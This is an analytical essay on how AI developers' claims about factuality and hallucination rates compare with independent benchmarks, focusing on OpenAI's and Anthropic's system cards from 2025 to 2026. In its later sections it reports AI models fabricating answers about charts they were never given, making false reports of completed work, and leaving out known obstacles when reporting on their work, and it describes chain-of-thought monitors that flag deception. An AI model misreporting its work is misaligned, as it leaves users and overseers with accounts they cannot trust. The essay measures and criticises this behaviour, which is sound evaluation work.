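# Checking AI developers' factuality claims against independent measurement

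## What a claim about factuality says, and what it leaves out

AI developers often announce a new language model with a figure for how much it reduces factual errors, and outside testers often publish very different figures for the same family of models. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported fewer factual errors in its GPT-5.5 models, including a 52.5% drop for the model announced in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

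Both figures can be right because they are based on two models with similar names, different sets of questions and different fractions. An error percentage means very little until the reader knows what it is a percentage of, and launch announcements and headlines tend to omit that.

### Factual, faithful, hallucinated

Factuality is agreement between a statement and the world. Faithfulness is agreement between a statement and a document the model is working from, such as a contract it is supposed to summarise. The two usually go together, but a statement can have either one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful, while "Mars" is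 faithful but false. A chatbot's answer can also be faithful but false when it accurately repeats an out-of-date page it found on the web.

Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call hallucination. Older work on machine translation and summarisation split hallucinations into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source text, and "extrinsic" ones, which add material that the source cannot confirm. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes both this scheme and a later one that sorts hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Bang and colleagues reject the later scheme and want "hallucination" to mean only inconsistency with the model's input or its training data. On their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is wrong but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games.

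The distinction is useful because a model that declines to answer more often will hallucinate less without knowing more, so progress on hallucination need not be progress on factuality. But the narrow definition is poorly suited to checking a company's announcement, because outsiders generally cannot see the training data. (Bang and colleagues themselves had to assume that Wikipedia was in it.) In practice, developers and outside testers both tend to use a broader sense, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI uses the web to help find factual errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, the paper behind the Artificial Analysis test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) take their answers from authoritative publications and explicitly choose not to measure against training data.

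A factuality result also depends on whether the model can look things up. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its training alone, without documents or web search. This isolates which facts it has learned and whether it can detect when it lacks one. The test does not show how often a product with a search tool misleads its users, because search can supply a missing fact or introduce a bad source.

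The numbers from these settings are on very different scales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts two tests side by side. On the first, which measures how often models introduce false information when they summarise news articles, the 15 best models scored between 1.8% and 5.4%. On the second, the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, 26 models scored between 22% and 94%. Stanford HAI warns that the scales are not directly comparable. But it gives the 22% to 94% range in its list of highlights without stating the denominator, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the worst model answers 94 questions in 100 falsely.

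### One set of answers, several error rates

Answers have to be marked before anyone can compute a rate. The grader that marks them is now usually another language model with written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a typical scheme for short factual questions, in which the grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. Adding that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", makes the answer incorrect, because under these rules a wrong name counts as an error even when hedged. "I don't know" is marked not attempted, which is an abstention.

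Suppose a model takes a closed-book test of 100 questions. It gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on the other 20. Here *c* stands for correct answers, *i* for incorrect answers and *a* for abstentions.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | i / (c + i + a) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Wrong answers out of attempted questions | i / (c + i) | 20 / 80 = 25% |
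| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | i / (i + a) | 20 / 40 = 50% |

Anyone could publish any of these as "the hallucination rate" without lying, but they measure different things. With all questions in the denominator, the rate is the chance that a question drawn from the test produces a false answer. With only attempted questions, it is the chance that an answer the model offers is false, which is probably what most people want to know when they read one. The 50% figure is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it does not have the right one, so it reflects the model's tendency to guess more than its knowledge.

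Artificial Analysis uses a rate of that last kind, as in GPT-5.5's 86%. The exact formula of Jackson and colleagues has one more term because their grader has a separate category for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the heat content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. With *p* for partial answers, their hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), so a partial answer increases only the denominator.

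Such a rate can look alarming for a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose a second model gets 90 of the same 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains once. Its wrong answers are 9% of all questions and about 9% of attempted ones, both far better than the first model's rates. But it gave a wrong answer to 9 of the 10 questions it did not answer correctly, so its rate on those questions is 90%, against 50% for the first model. Whether the second model is "less factual" depends on the use. It is clearly the better model for a trivia quiz, but in a system that should pass hard cases to a human, its tendency to guess rather than abstain is a defect that the other two rates would not show.

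Jackson and colleagues therefore publish two more numbers next to the hallucination rate. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and the net score is that percentage minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The first model has an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 40, and the second has an accuracy of 90% and a net score of 81. Readers can calculate the share of all questions a model got wrong from its accuracy and hallucination rate together, but not from the hallucination rate alone.

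### When the answer is a page long

Short questions are easy to grade because each has one answer. People mostly ask chatbots for longer answers, which can contain dozens of factual claims, some right and some wrong. When OpenAI released SimpleQA, it called it an open question whether skill at short factual answers carries over to long ones.

For long answers there are two natural rates, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports both:

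- The claim-level rate is wrong factual claims divided by all factual claims.
- The response-level rate is responses with at least one factual error divided by all responses.

The response-level error rate is normally much higher than the claim-level rate, because a response counts as wrong if even one of its claims is wrong. If each claim has probability *q* of being wrong, each response contains *m* claims, and errors are independent, then the share of responses with an error is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With 5% of claims wrong and 10 claims per response, about 40% of responses contain an error.

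Now suppose a new model gets only 3% of its claims wrong but writes longer answers, with 20 claims each. Its claim-level error rate has fallen by two fifths, but its response-level rate has risen to about 46%. A developer could truthfully announce an improvement while a user who counts answers with errors truthfully reports that things got worse. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that mistakes one person for another gets many details wrong, so the formula overstates the gap, though the direction is right. OpenAI gave more claims per response as the reason GPT-5.5 improved much more on the claim-level rate than on the response-level rate.

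A weakness of the claim-level rate is that it depends on what the grader counts as one claim, so two testers could agree about every fact in a response and still publish different rates. "She was born in Lyon in 1950" could be one claim or two. If the city is right and the year is wrong, a grader that treats the sentence as one claim records one error in one claim, while a grader that splits it records one error in two.

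### Fewer than what?

Launch announcements favour relative reductions, which express the change as a share of the old rate. An absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 5 points. A fall from 2% to 1% is also a 50% relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is only 1 point.

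A reader who has only the figure of 52.5% cannot tell whether the error rate fell from 2% to 0.95% or from 40% to 19%, which would still leave the model wrong about nearly one claim in five. The size of the headline figure also depends on whether errors or correct answers are counted. The model that went from 10% wrong to 5% wrong went from 90% right to 95% right, so the same result can be reported as "50% fewer errors" or "about 6% more correct answers".

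The phrase "fewer wrong claims" is also ambiguous because it could mean a lower count or a lower rate. A model that writes half as much at the same error rate makes half as many wrong claims. Users might well welcome that, but it is not evidence that what the model does assert has become more reliable.

### Who did the measuring

Factuality figures reach the public in a few kinds of document. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, covering its tests and risks. Most of its results are the developer's own. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that, unless otherwise noted, its results come from evaluations OpenAI ran offline, meaning outside the live product. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to give different models the same test. A leaderboard ranks many models by their benchmark scores, and its operator usually updates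 it as new models come out.

"Audit" is the loosest of these words. It can mean outsiders putting questions to a consumer chatbot and checking the replies, or something closer to financial auditing, in which a third party verifies a company's claims with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concerns the second kind. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Such rules are relevant because, according to the paper, many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it.

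Shared benchmarks would make factuality claims at launch easy to check, but developers rarely use them to support those claims. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on common tests of capabilities such as coding and mathematics, but most entries in its table for common tests of safety, fairness and factuality are blank. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies test these things internally, but they rarely use tests that anyone else can run.

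In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". That is a fair complaint, but an evaluation can be independent in some respects and not in others, so it is better to ask separately who wrote the questions, who ran the model, who graded the answers, who paid, and who could have stopped publication. Each of these people can affect the result. Whoever writes the questions sets their difficulty and subject. Whoever runs the model chooses its version and settings, including how long it may reason and whether it may search. The grader decides how strictly to mark a half-right answer.

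SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both combine some independence with some developer involvement. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA's questions but released them, so any outsider can run and grade the test. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Omniscience and runs it. For the original 2025 version, however, it chose a Google model as grader, saying that this model agreed best with human markers, and it also ranks Google's models. It tested GPT-5.5 with access that OpenAI granted before release, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Still, Artificial Analysis published the 86% in the same post that declared GPT-5.5 the leading model, which is decent evidence that early access did not stop it from reporting an unfavorable result in this case.

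*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the infrastructure needed to run it, which includes computing power, funding, data and access to the model. In a 2025 joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that testers who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. Testers who lack the infrastructure to repeat a measurement on a model's next version depend on others to do it.

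A developer's power to withhold results is the hardest to see from outside. If a developer runs ten sets of questions and publishes only the three that came out well, every published number may be accurate while the overall impression is false. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Outside evaluators typically get access when a company volunteers it or commissions and pays for the work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

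The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and Transluce according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), issued a minimum standard called AEF-1 in 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise it as requiring that evaluators have adequate access, computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present the results. But most work on building independent testing focuses on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), refers to evidence about critical capabilities and safety mitigations, and Kalkar and colleagues criticise plans for licensed verification bodies for the same narrow focus. Factual errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong drug dose or court deadline, fall largely outside this work.

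## What OpenAI reports about its own models

Outside audits mostly don't cover factual errors, so the first factuality figures for a new model usually come from its developer. OpenAI has published a long series of these figures. Over 2025 and 2026, it repeatedly changed the prompts, the kind of error it counted and the amount of detail it gave, so readers can rarely compare two consecutive announcements directly.

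OpenAI does publish regressions, at least in system cards. An early example is the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which gives o3 a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, OpenAI's closed-book test of publicly known facts about people, against 16% for the older o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The figures fit this explanation, because o1 must have abstained on more than a third of the questions and o3 on roughly a tenth, whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones.

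### GPT-5: the fullest disclosure

The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is OpenAI's most detailed description of its method. The GPT-5 release had two main models. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o. The second, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3 and, like o3, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o3, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grader model, also with web access, identified the factual claims in each response and checked them for minor and major errors. People who checked a sample of claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The share of claims with errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. In the same comparisons, the share of responses with at least one major error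 was 44% lower for gpt-5-main and 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI also printed the values behind these reductions in a chart. The last column below follows from the second and fourth.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
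| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

The result for gpt-5-thinking is more clearly an improvement than the one for gpt-5-main. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made 0.5 fewer correct claims per response and about 0.8 fewer wrong ones. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 0.9 fewer correct claims per response and only about 0.4 fewer wrong ones. Its claim-level error rate did fall, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop in wrong claims, but someone who wants thorough answers might reasonably dislike that trade-off. The percentages in the text don't show it, and OpenAI deserves some credit for including the count of correct claims.

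The table's claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, while its response-level rate counts only major ones. This is probably the main reason gpt-5-thinking's two rates, 4.5% and 4.8%, are nearly equal. At about 7.5 claims per response, a 4.5% claim-level rate would put at least one error in about 29% of responses if errors were independent. The 4.8% response-level rate means that about 95% of responses had no major errors, not that they had no errors at all.

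OpenAI also ran a second test, on prompts from two public benchmarks for long answers. LongFact consists of model-written questions that ask for detailed responses, either about specific things such as people and places or about broad concepts. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The grading had two steps:

1. o3 read a response and listed every factual claim in it that was relevant to the prompt.
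2. OpenAI grouped the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch, with the original prompt and response, to another instance of o3. That instance used a browsing tool to mark each claim true, false or unsure.

On this test, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, both with and without browsing. That is a reduction of more than 80%, compared with 65% on ChatGPT-style prompts. Both tests compared the same two models, so the choice of prompts and grading procedure alone can change the reported reduction by 15 percentage points or more. The o3 model graded its own answers as well as gpt-5-thinking's. If graders favour their own answers, this would have narrowed the gap, so it is not an obvious reason to distrust the result.

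### GPT-5.2: two descriptions on one day

OpenAI described the factuality of GPT-5.2 Thinking in two documents on December 11, 2025. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), the launch post, reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of ChatGPT queries. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors on production-like prompts. Readers would expect a much larger improvement from the post than from the system card.

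An appendix to the launch post explains part of the difference. It reports the share of answers without errors, from which the error rates here are calculated. With search, the error rate fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 6.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a relative reduction of about 31% and an absolute one of 2.7 points. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of under 6%, so nearly all of the advertised gain depends on the search tool.

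The settings may have helped too. OpenAI ran each model at its highest available reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. This was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new level, "xhigh", for GPT-5.2. The newer model may therefore have had more thinking time as well as better training, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. The post discloses these settings and warns that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves.

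The size of a reported improvement probably also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The AI news site Aigazine relayed results from the card for three models. The share of responses with a major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If Aigazine copied the values correctly, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2's improvement is about 34% over GPT-5.1 but only about 21% over GPT-5. Launch posts normally compare a model with the one it replaces, which is sensible but makes the improvement look larger after a weak release.

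Aigazine's figures also include a claim-level error rate of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Over the same interval, the rate of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The same model tested the same way would not improve this much on one measure while getting this much worse on the other, so the prompts, the grader or the model version must have changed. I would not put much weight on Aigazine's figures, which are a secondhand reading of a chart, but the discrepancy is large.

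OpenAI also broke the results down by topic, using a model to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was under 1% in all five. If that rate is the share of individual claims that are wrong, as seems likely, a response with ten claims, each with a 1% chance of error, would contain an error about 10% of the time.

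### GPT-5.5 and "23% more likely"

For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI switched to user-flagged prompts, real conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI describes these prompts as especially prone to hallucination and not representative of its traffic. They can also favour a newer model in the comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, and that its responses contained a factual error 3% less often. It attributed the difference between these figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

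That explanation is plausible under the formula for independent errors from the previous section, 1 − (1 − q)^m. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 8 claims per response and 5% of them were wrong. Then 1 − 0.95^8 = 33.7% of its responses would contain an error. A 23% cut would lower the claim-level error rate to 3.85%. If GPT-5.5 made 10 claims per response, then 1 − 0.9615^10 = 32.5% of its responses would contain an error. The two extra claims would offset most of the gain, leaving a relative reduction of about 3.5%, very close to what OpenAI reported.

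But this calculation takes "23% more likely to be correct" to mean "23% fewer wrong claims". Read literally, the phrase means that the share of correct claims was multiplied by 1.23. Since the resulting share can't exceed 100%, at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts would have been correct (1 / 1.23 = 0.813), and at least about 19% would have been wrong.

It would be satisfying if the arithmetic ruled this out, but it doesn't. Here are both readings with invented starting rates and the same rise from 8 to 10 claims per response:

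| Reading | Claims wrong, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Responses with an error, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% fewer wrong claims | 5% → 3.85% | 33.7% → 32.5% |
| Correct share up by 23% | 40% → 26.2% | 98.3% → 95.2% |

Both rows reproduce the 3% drop. In the second, almost every response contains an error before and after, so even a large improvement in claim accuracy hardly changes the response-level rate. I think the first reading is much more likely, because a claim-level error rate of 40% would be about three times the worst figure in the GPT-5 card, which is high even for prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them. Still, OpenAI's sentence fits both readings, and GPT-5.4 gets about one claim in twenty wrong on the first and about two in five wrong on the second. OpenAI's text gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of claims. The card has a chart of the results,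 but readers should not need it to understand a sentence about accuracy.

### Does the system card explain the 52.5%?

The claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, were more prominent. In the launch post OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. (GPT-5.3 Instant was the natural baseline because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.)

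The system card explains how OpenAI ran the test but does not mention either figure in its section on hallucinations. There OpenAI describes three sets of prompts:

- "Factuality heavy" prompts represent ChatGPT conversations that turn on facts. OpenAI calls this its primary set.
- "User flagged failures" are conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models.
- "High stakes" prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial ones.

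A grader model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. OpenAI reports error rates by claim and by response, and this time a response counts as wrong if it contains any factual error, not only a major one. OpenAI describes the outcome as "significant improvements" on every set, particularly in high-stakes domains, but gives the results only in a chart.

The text identifies the set of prompts and the type of grader behind the 52.5%, but omits the number of prompts, which model did the grading, whether the tested models could search the web, and GPT-5.3 Instant's error rate. OpenAI also warns that it deliberately chose hard prompts and that the values do not reflect how often ChatGPT gets things wrong in ordinary use.

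In the launch post, OpenAI gave figures for the high-stakes and user-flagged sets but not for the primary set, which is closest to what people ordinarily ask. OpenAI promises improvements "across the board", and the card's text supports this. But the post also describes the high-stakes gains as the largest, so 52.5% is the best of three results. It is reasonable to lead with that figure, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film date, but readers who take it as the general improvement will overestimate that improvement.

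The launch post also does not specify whether "fewer" refers to a count or a rate, and it advertises tighter answers, which alone would lower the count. The card suggests a rate, since OpenAI says it measured one. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers also got longer on the card's health tests, from an average of 1,724 to 1,922 characters on the main one, so brevity probably does not explain the improvement, at least on medical questions.

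### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the next most capable; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) returns to using only user-flagged prompts and replaces the claim-level rate with the share of cases in which the new model repeats the specific error the user had reported. OpenAI reports that Sol made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported error significantly less often.

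The new measure is useful because the grader only has to check for one known mistake from a flagged conversation, which is easier than searching a whole response for errors. But a model can avoid that mistake and make a different one, and the July result suggests that this happened fairly often. If Sol repeated far fewer of the old errors while the share of responses with any error barely changed, other errors must have replaced many of them.

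Four weeks later, in August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports results on the same three prompt sets used in May. Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three. Luna reduced them by more than 60% on the high-stakes set but only by about 30% on the factuality-heavy and user-flagged sets.

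OpenAI reported "slightly fewer errors" for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol and "roughly 60% fewer" for the August version. These claims do not conflict, because the tests used different prompts and compared the versions with different models. The July version was compared with GPT-5.5, a reasoning model. The August version was compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI deployed at a low reasoning effort and which presumably made more errors. For a time the two versions were in use under the same name, the July one in OpenAI's coding and work products and the August one in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because they account for most usage. If it also used those settings for the hallucination tests, the August figure is closer to everyday conditions than GPT-5.2's was.

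I wouldn't rely on a figure that combines these two reductions. A 52.5% cut followed by a 60% cut would leave 0.475 × 0.40 = 19% of the original errors, so August's Sol would make about 81% fewer errors on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant did. But OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June, so Sol may not have been measured against the model from the May announcement. In the August card, OpenAI also cautions, about its tests for disallowed content, that graders and datasets change over time and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. The same caution surely applies here. And OpenAI did not say in words in August whether the 60% refers to claims or to responses.

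OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one hallucination test, which uses user-flagged prompts and the same two measures as in July. OpenAI found that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors. The advantage was greatest at very low reasoning settings. The results appear only in a chart, with no percentages in the text. OpenAI warns more firmly than before against treating these error rates as production rates, which it expects to be much lower.

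The warning is right, but it makes the remaining results hard to use. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on typical prompts. It gives no comparable figure for Astra, only a one-word description and a chart of rates that it says do not represent normal use.

OpenAI used the same format in the autumn. User-flagged cases are the only test listed under hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI claimed more in its launch post for the smaller GPT-6 models, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which has a section on factuality and describes Astra's performance in that area as state of the art. The test in the Astra card cannot support that claim, because it compares Astra with another OpenAI model and not with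 rivals' models.

By November factuality was no longer a headline topic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding workflows, cybersecurity and alignment, but none on factuality. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through all seven points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and none is about factual accuracy. The closest is a regression in which both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Someone relying on such a report might find this failure of honesty worse than a wrong date, but a test of factual claims about the world would not detect it.

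### Made-up facts in ordinary conversations

OpenAI also reports figures on fabrication, which it classifies as deception or misalignment. These tests count answers that misrepresent what a model found or did, including invented facts and citations, but not ordinary mistakes. They are worth reading alongside the hallucination sections because several use ordinary traffic instead of hand-picked hard cases, and because the results are more mixed.

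For GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI ran monitors over large samples of real traffic from before the release. The monitors read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The newer model did worse on another test in the same system card. OpenAI took questions about scientific charts, removed the charts, and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered in about 34% of cases. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered in 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a bare integer, and in 54% when it did not. OpenAI says the model put following the format ahead of abstaining. That explains part of the rise, but the rate also rose from 34% to 54% without a strict format.

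Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tried to estimate how often such behaviour would occur. It took typical ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and used another model to label the result. Fabricated facts appeared to be more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms, and said it would investigate. The same card reports that GPT-5.5 makes fewer factual errors on conversations that users flagged. The two results are compatible, since the prompts and definitions differ, but only the result on flagged conversations is in the section on hallucinations.

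OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol with a revised method. It forecast a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in false reports of completed work. It also addressed an apparent rise in fabricated facts, which it did not count among the significant changes. It gave two decent reasons for not worrying about the rise, which were that the overall rate was very low and that the labelling model was known to be imprecise for this category. To test the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own past conversations and compared them with the real ones. The median error in the estimated rates was a factor of 1.5, so the method probably cannot detect small changes in rare behaviour.

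### What comparisons between siblings can support

These tests are best for showing whether a new model makes fewer errors than the one it replaces, because both models get the same prompts and the same grader, so many of the grader's faults cancel. If the grader misses half of all errors for both models, a true fall from 10% to 5% is measured as a fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the relative reduction is still 50%. A grader that catches every error but also rejects 2% of correct claims would report a fall from 11.8% to 6.9%, a reduction of about 42%, so the developer's figure would understate the gain. The comparison can get the direction of the change wrong only if the grader treats the two models differently, for instance because it misses more errors when they are written in the newer model's style.

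The prompts are the other strength. OpenAI has conversations from hundreds of millions of users and can run its models with the same search tools those users have. Very few outsiders could assemble a test as close to real use. OpenAI has also published enough unflattering results, such as o3's on PersonQA and the "slightly fewer" errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, that I would be surprised if it had invented its improvements. I believe GPT-5.5 Instant does make fewer errors on medical and legal questions than GPT-5.3 Instant.

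Users cannot tell from these results how often ChatGPT is wrong. Most of the 2026 results come from prompts that OpenAI chose for difficulty, and GPT-5 Thinking, the only model with claim-level error rates from two rounds of production-like testing, apparently had a rate of 4.5% in one and 1.1% in the other. The figures also do not help anyone choose between developers, because in these tests OpenAI compares its models only with each other. A model that is a 60% improvement on a poor predecessor could still be less accurate than competitors' models.

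Outsiders also cannot repeat most of the tests. Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to release its users' conversations, even with names removed, but it does not explain why OpenAI does not name the grading model or state the number of prompts. The exception is the LongFact and FActScore test from August 2025. OpenAI used public prompts, named the grader and printed the exact grading instructions, so anyone with access to the models could have rerun the test and disputed the result. OpenAI did not include that test in its cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

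## What Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers report

OpenAI's rivals also make factuality claims, but each reports a different quantity. Anthropic subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Google gives the percentage of questions its models answer correctly. xAI has published the share of claims that are wrong, and DeepSeek has announced a percentage drop without giving the rates before and after. Converting one of these measures into another requires numbers that the developers mostly leave out, so readers can't rank the companies by comparing their announcements.

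### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is generally available with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. To measure factual accuracy, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without web search on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57, presumably as a fraction of all questions, which would be 57 percentage points.

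Anyone can get these questions, which makes the result easier to check than most of what OpenAI published in 2026. But very different models can have the same net score:

| Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Net score | Wrong out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0% | 43% | 57 | 0% |
| 70% | 13% | 17% | 57 | 43% |
| 78.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 57 | 100% |

The last column shows the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it, but without its category for partly correct answers. A model with a net score of 57 could have any hallucination rate. Anthropic also published the breakdown into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, but only as a chart.

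Claude models perform very differently on accuracy and on avoiding hallucinations. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the previous generation, reports that the new Claude model (apparently Fable 5) ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, so a developer could present the result as a strength or a weakness depending on which ranking it cited.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5, though within the error bars. Anthropic explains that the new model abstains less, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Since the net score barely changed, the extra answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. Some users would accept more errors to get more correct answers, but that is a poor trade for anyone who can't check them.

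An outsider who tests Fable 5.1 might get a different number for several reasons. The two configurations share the same weights, but Fable 5.1's safeguards can hand a conversation about biology or cybersecurity to an older model, which may know less. Anthropic's text does not name the grader. The model's training data runs to June 2026, months after Artificial Analysis released the public questions, so the data may include some of the answers.

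### What a full breakdown shows

Anthropic reported a wider set of tests in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It separates factual hallucinations, where the model makes up facts about the world, from input hallucinations, where the model makes up something about its own situation, such as a file it never received.

Anthropic tested for factual hallucinations in English with three closed-book tests: AA-Omniscience, Google's SimpleQA Verified and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. A fourth test, Google's ECLeKTic, covers 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages, and was translated into the other 11. To answer a Hebrew question based on an Indonesian article, the model has to use a fact that probably appeared only in Indonesian in its training data.

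Anthropic gives these results in charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that goes through the card, puts Mythos Preview at 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. For the other two tests it gives enough to work out every rate:

| | 100Q-Hard | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.1% | 32.7% |
| Unsure | 12.9% | 55.2% |
| Incorrect | 27.0% | 12.1% |
| Net score | 33.1 | 20.6 |
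| Wrong out of attempted questions | 31% | 27% |
| Wrong out of questions not answered correctly | 68% | 18% |

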